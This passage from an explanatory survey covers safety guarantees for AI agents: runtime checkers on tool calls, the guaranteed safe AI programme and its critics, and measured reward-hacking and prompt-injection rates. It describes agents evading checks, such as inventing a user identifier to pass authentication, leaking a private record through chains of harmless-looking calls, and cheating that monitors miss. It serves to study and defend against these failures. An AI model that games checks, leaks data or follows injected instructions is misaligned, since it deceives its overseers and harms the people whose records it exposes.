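where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding 5 to every score leaves all these probabilities unchanged, but it turns an expected cost of −3 into +2 and reverses the verdict. Safe RLHF avoids this problem because its safety labels tie the zero point to human judgements. HC-RLHF leaves those labels out, so "expected cost below zero" does not correspond to any fixed amount of harm.

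Finally, the same cost model is used in both training and testing. If training produces a kind of harmful answer that the cost model scores as harmless, testing on new prompts will not expose the error. A developer could avoid this by asking people to judge the final model's answers. If they found no harm in 299 independent answers, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence, as with the test flights, that they would judge at most 1% of the model's answers to prompts of the same kind harmful.

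### Formal rules for tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than text because each has a name and a list of arguments. Several systems from 2025 place a checker between the agent and its tools. AgentSpec applies rules that people write, ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents, and VeriGuard generates verified code. *Soteria* (2026) defines precisely what such a checker can enforce. It represents a run of the agent as a trace, which is a list of tool calls with their arguments and results. Each tool has a precondition on its inputs, and each specification is a logical formula about the trace. A run conforms if every call meets its precondition and the trace satisfies every specification.

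Suppose a customer-service agent must not send anything outside the company after opening a private record. A checker that looks at one tool call at a time can miss a violation. The agent might open a record, copy it to a shared folder and email a link to the folder, and each call looks ordinary on its own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites reported success rates above 90% for STAC, a collection of attacks built from such chains of harmless-looking calls.

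The automata described earlier solve this by recording what has already happened. If every rule is a safety property, the checker can update an automaton after each call and block any call that would lead to its Violated state. No executed trace can then break a rule, whatever the language model writes. The proof needs no transition probabilities, and it holds for a model of any size, even one an attacker controls.

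This guarantee requires the checker to inspect every call before it runs and to detect the violation from the call itself. If a rule forbids reading files that contain passwords, the checker may detect the password only after the tool has returned the file. Blocking calls also cannot guarantee that an agent meets a deadline, such as locking an account within three calls of unlocking it, because the locking tool may fail. To guarantee that, engineers would have to compute a safe set, which requires a model of the tools. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the guarantees of runtime monitors such as AgentSpec as one-step or short-horizon.

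Many checkers also depend on a language model for part of their input. *MENTOR* (2026) translates a written manual into a formal specification and uses a deterministic program to decide which calls to block. It can return advice to the agent or, like a pre-shield, prevent the model from generating an unsafe call. But requests and some tool results are in ordinary language, so a second language model must first label the events that the rules mention. If that model overlooks a private record, the program still applies its rules correctly to the labels, but the agent can send the record outside the company.

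### How agents behave under a checker

The proof about the checker does not show that the agent will complete its task or avoid harm. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents in long customer-service-style interactions. The checkers intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before running out of turns.

Most violations by the strongest agents in that study came from what it calls integrity leaks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the example of a model that invents a user identifier to get past an authentication check. If the refund rule requires only an identity check before payment, an agent that passes the check with an invented identifier satisfies the rule and still pays the wrong person. To prevent this, the rule has to require an identifier from a trusted source.

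*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions with a checker could raise the share of completed tasks, because some of those actions would have silently corrupted a record and made the task impossible to finish. Checking adds little computing time, since according to the survey a simple rule takes milliseconds to evaluate.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Rules for tool calls do not cover what happens after the call, such as what a customer does with an email. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using a model of the world to cover these consequences. The proposed programme has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

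| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| World model, which predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | Ordinary language that another AI system interprets | Comprehensive rules in a formal language |
| Verifier, which checks the AI against the other two | A standard set of tests | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |

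Model checking a drone's policy already has this structure. The programme would extend it to AI systems that could do catastrophic damage. The world model could be a probability distribution over theories, as in the Bayesian harm bounds. It could represent people by a set of possible behaviours instead of an exact prediction.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, biology and society have no complete set of symbolic rules. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered errors in the code, not the landing itself. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is much harder. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation,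 a developer would not even know whose minds to model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the programme only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the supporters' main reply, that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 40, and a proof that holds for every value below 50 covers both. Monitors can check whether reality departs from the model and, if it does, switch to a cautious backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is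 safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, but someone has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$.

The disagreement is therefore about whether sound models can be narrow enough to be useful. A model in which readers might do anything after any message is sound, but no message could be approved under it. In the comments on that reply, one critic dismisses the programme as "vaporware", and another asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers with a more limited goal. For DNA synthesis, biosafety experts would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper would have to prevent the machine from making anything else, so nobody would need to simulate a human body. This answers Dickson's virus example, but it leaves the judgement about harm to the experts who approve the list, and the proposal includes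 no similar list for persuasive text.

Omohundro also accepts that direct verification of large language models is unlikely to be practical. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition failed on many vision transformers far smaller than any large language model. Omohundro would instead require the AI to supply a proof with each solution, which a simple program can check. Better automated theorem proving makes such proofs easier to produce, but it does not make a proof about the wrong world model any safer. The tool-call checkers of 2026 apply a small part of the programme to software, using contracts for tools in place of a world model.

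### Measured cheating rates

For most language-model agents, the available evidence is measured rates. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

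A rate of 0.8% is an estimate, and the bound it supports depends on the number of runs. If the runs are independent, two cheating runs in 250 would give a 95% upper bound of about 2.5%, while eight in 1,000 would give 1.4%. Repeating the same 25 scenarios does not show how the agent behaves in others. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations and an agent cheated in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations in which it cheats would still be about 11%.

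A model's measured cheating rate can vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the best result on CheatBench, but it was nearly three times the model's rate on Gray Swan's test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to monitor its evaluations for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower-bound estimates of how often models cheat, because the monitor may miss some cases. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, so the developer would also have to bound the share of cheating that the monitor misses.

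Small failure rates add up over many tasks, as Gray Swan points out. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Attackers can also deliberately create opportunities for an agent to fail. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Attacks on the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts and learns from the failures could succeed far more often.
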